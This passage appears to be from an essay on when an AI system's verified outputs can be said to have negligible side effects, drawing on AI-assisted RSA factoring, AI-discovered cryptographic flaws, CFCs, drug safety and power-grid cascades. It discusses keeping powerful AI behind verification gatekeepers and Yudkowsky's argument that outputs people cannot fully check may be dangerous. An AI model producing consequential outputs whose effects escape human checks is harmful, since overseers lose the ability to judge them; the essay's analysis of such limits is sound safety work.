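RSA, one of the most common encryption methods, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. RSA-896 is a 270-digit (896-bit) number that serves as a public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two factors, which Weis found with Claude on September 19.

Anyone can check the factorization of RSA-896 with one multiplication, and can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics processors running nonstop for those ten days. Because RSA-896 has only one pair of prime factors, Claude had no choice in what to report, so the steerable influence is practically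 zero.

The factors don't unlock anything either, but they matter as evidence of how much it would cost to attack real keys. By the standard formula for the fastest known method on ordinary computers, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. That would be some 900 GPU-years, or $16 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The formula is only a rough guide, and the cost is already falling. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper both to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them.

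This poses little risk to most people. McPherrin (2026) points out in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the web's certificate system abandoned 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago and that keys today have at least 2,048 bits. By the same formula, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896. The risk is to anyone who still owns equipment that trusts the shorter keys, such as an old industrial controller that accepts any software update with a valid 1,024-bit signature.

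On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a potentially more serious case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone noticed them, and an attacker would gain the same power from them whichever system found them. Their influence is therefore almost entirely inherent. Since the two companies found such flaws independently, others probably can too.

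The companies limited the damage by telling the US government, restricting access to the findings and not publishing their methods. They also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They and the government say the public faces no immediate threat. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch encryption faster and told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that secure ordinary websites. The agency didn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken those methods.

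Keeping the details of a weakness secret offers limited protection, because attackers who hear that it exists know that a search for it can succeed. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and encryption introduced in 2027 can't protect a message copied in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argue that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a reasonable defense of looking for weaknesses, but it implies that the effects are large.

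Even an impractical result can change what people do. Anthropic also found a way to attack structured lattices with a quantum computer. Against even the smallest versions of the current standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no computer will ever perform. CIRG still advised users to choose the highest security level their systems can support, and asked standards bodies to approve alternatives with different designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. The advice is sensible because somebody may improve the attack, but following it can make encryption less efficient for everyone.

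### Drugs and refrigerants

Molecules affect the physical world directly, and researchers have measured how often approved drugs turn out to have safety problems. A 2017 JAMA study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues covered all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 through 2010. For 71 of them (32 percent), a safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice. Half of these 71 had their first such event more than about four years after approval.

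The study started from every approval, so it avoids the bias of a collection of known failures. But the rate is easy to misread, because companies withdrew only three of the drugs, and a warning may only mean that doctors have to watch for a rare reaction. Clinical trials also aren't proofs, since a trial that treats 1,000 patients has an 82 percent chance of including no cases of a side effect that strikes one patient in 5,000. Someone who thinks unmodeled influence is negligible in narrow domains could fairly answer that the human body isn't a narrow domain.

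That answer doesn't work for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because the chemistry of refrigeration was well understood. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors looked for a nontoxic, nonflammable replacement. CFCs met both requirements, largely because they hardly react with anything.

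Chlorofluorocarbons are chemically stable, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields people from that light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

A verifier with a perfect model of a kitchen would have approved CFCs as a refrigerant, and its proof would still be correct today. Limiting the designers' choices wouldn't have helped, because the chemical stability that satisfied the specification also caused the harm to the ozone layer. Studying one refrigerator wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since its effect on the ozone layer is negligible, but by the 1980s industry was producing roughly a million metric tons of CFCs a year.

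### Many devices that follow the same rule

Power grids are at the top of Ammann's list, and their physics is very well understood. The devices attached to them follow simple published rules rather than human decisions, but devices that follow the same rule can all act at the same moment.

Germany once required small solar installations to switch off if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, just over the normal 50. This was a sensible precaution when there were only a few thousand of them. By about 2011 there were so many that a brief rise in frequency on a sunny day could have removed far more power than the 3,000 MW that the continental European grid holds in reserve for sudden losses. The government ordered owners to have several hundred thousand installations adjusted so that they wouldn't all switch off together.

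Every device met its specification. A proof about a single installation could safely assume that the installation doesn't affect the frequency. If hundreds of thousands of proofs made the same assumption, it would be false for the installations taken together.

Germany acted before a blackout happened, but a mass disconnection occurred in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, found that a faulty transmission line had caused a series of short voltage dips. Data centers have equipment that switches them to backup power when it detects a disturbance. Some of this equipment counts the dips and keeps the data center on backup power after three in a minute. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once. The grid kept running, but the voltage rose and operators had to bring it back down.

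This is direct evidence that demand can fall by more than the entire output of the imaginary district in the earlier examples without anyone making a decision. It doesn't show how often an AI's schedule would trigger such a response. The fault that caused the drop in Virginia would have occurred under any schedule. But a planner that routes more power over a weak line would make such faults more likely, and a model with a fixed demand forecast would miss the resulting drop in demand.

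Supply chains, another of Ammann's candidates, have a slower version of the same problem. A shop that orders extra stock as a precaution makes demand look higher to its supplier, who then orders extra as well. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, because small changes in what customers buy become large swings in orders at the factory.

### Whether outputs that matter can be checked

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, argues that verification can't protect people from a very capable system. He is concerned with outputs powerful enough to keep the world safe from other dangerous AI. People would have to foresee the consequences of such an output to use it safely. But an AI is worth asking only if it considers options they wouldn't think of, so they can't trace everything its answer would do. On this view, any output that people can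 check for safety is too weak to matter much.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample to a simple version of this argument. Nobody can read its 17 million lines, yet everyone can be confident that the theorem is true because small, well-understood programs checked the proof. People can therefore check answers far beyond their own ability.

Yudkowsky's argument, however, is about checking consequences, and the evidence from cryptography supports it. A weakness in encryption may be easy to confirm but still dangerous to publish. The two companies had to consult officials to decide what to disclose, since no proof could have settled that question.

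Ammann replies that no single output has to be decisive. Each application can be narrow, but the method for producing them covers many fields, and thousands of modest results could together secure the software and infrastructure that an attacker would need to exploit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the method's feasibility, and about the dangers of powerful AI when they argue for its importance. Another critic asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used dangerous systems only for tasks with provably sound and unique answers. ARIA's change of course answers part of the complaint, because a programme that aims for resilience needs only useful results. The original plan, which would have put all powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, faced Yudkowsky's dilemma.

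If modest benefits add up, side effects may too. Suppose each verified firewall design has a one in 1,000 chance of resting on a false assumption about the hardware. If 1,000 power stations use 1,000 independent designs, on average one station will be exposed. If they all use the same design, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none is exposed and a 0.1 percent chance that all are. The average is the same, but society can cope with one failed power station much more easily than with a thousand. Engineers who trust the firewall may also connect equipment they would otherwise have kept offline, which would make the rare failure worse.

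Modest outputs are a good answer to Yudkowsky only if their side effects stay separate. Side effects that pass through something the outputs share, such as the ozone layer, the frequency of a power grid or a common design, grow along with the benefits and can grow faster once they cross a threshold.

### When "negligible" is a fair description

It is fair to call an output's unmodeled influence negligible when all of the following hold:

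- The specification leaves the AI almost no choice, or people discard everything except a short answer.
- The answer doesn't give anyone a harmful ability they didn't already have.
- Few copies are in use, or somebody has put a limit on their combined effect.

The bare statement that the Riemann hypothesis is true passes easily. The factors of a cryptographic key in use satisfy the first condition but fail the second. CFCs failed the third. A day-ahead schedule for one small district might pass if it barely affects prices, but running the same software in every district would require a new assessment.

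Whether an influence is negligible also depends on who is asking. A homeowner can ignore the effect of one solar roof on the grid's frequency, but the grid's operator has to plan for all the roofs. Factoring RSA-896 would make no difference to someone with an up-to-date browser, but it should worry the operator of a factory that can't replace its old controllers. Knowledge of the narrow domain isn't enough to support a developer's claim that an output's influence is negligible for everyone. Midgley's team were leading experts on refrigerants, but the warning about the ones they developed came 46 years later from two atmospheric chemists.
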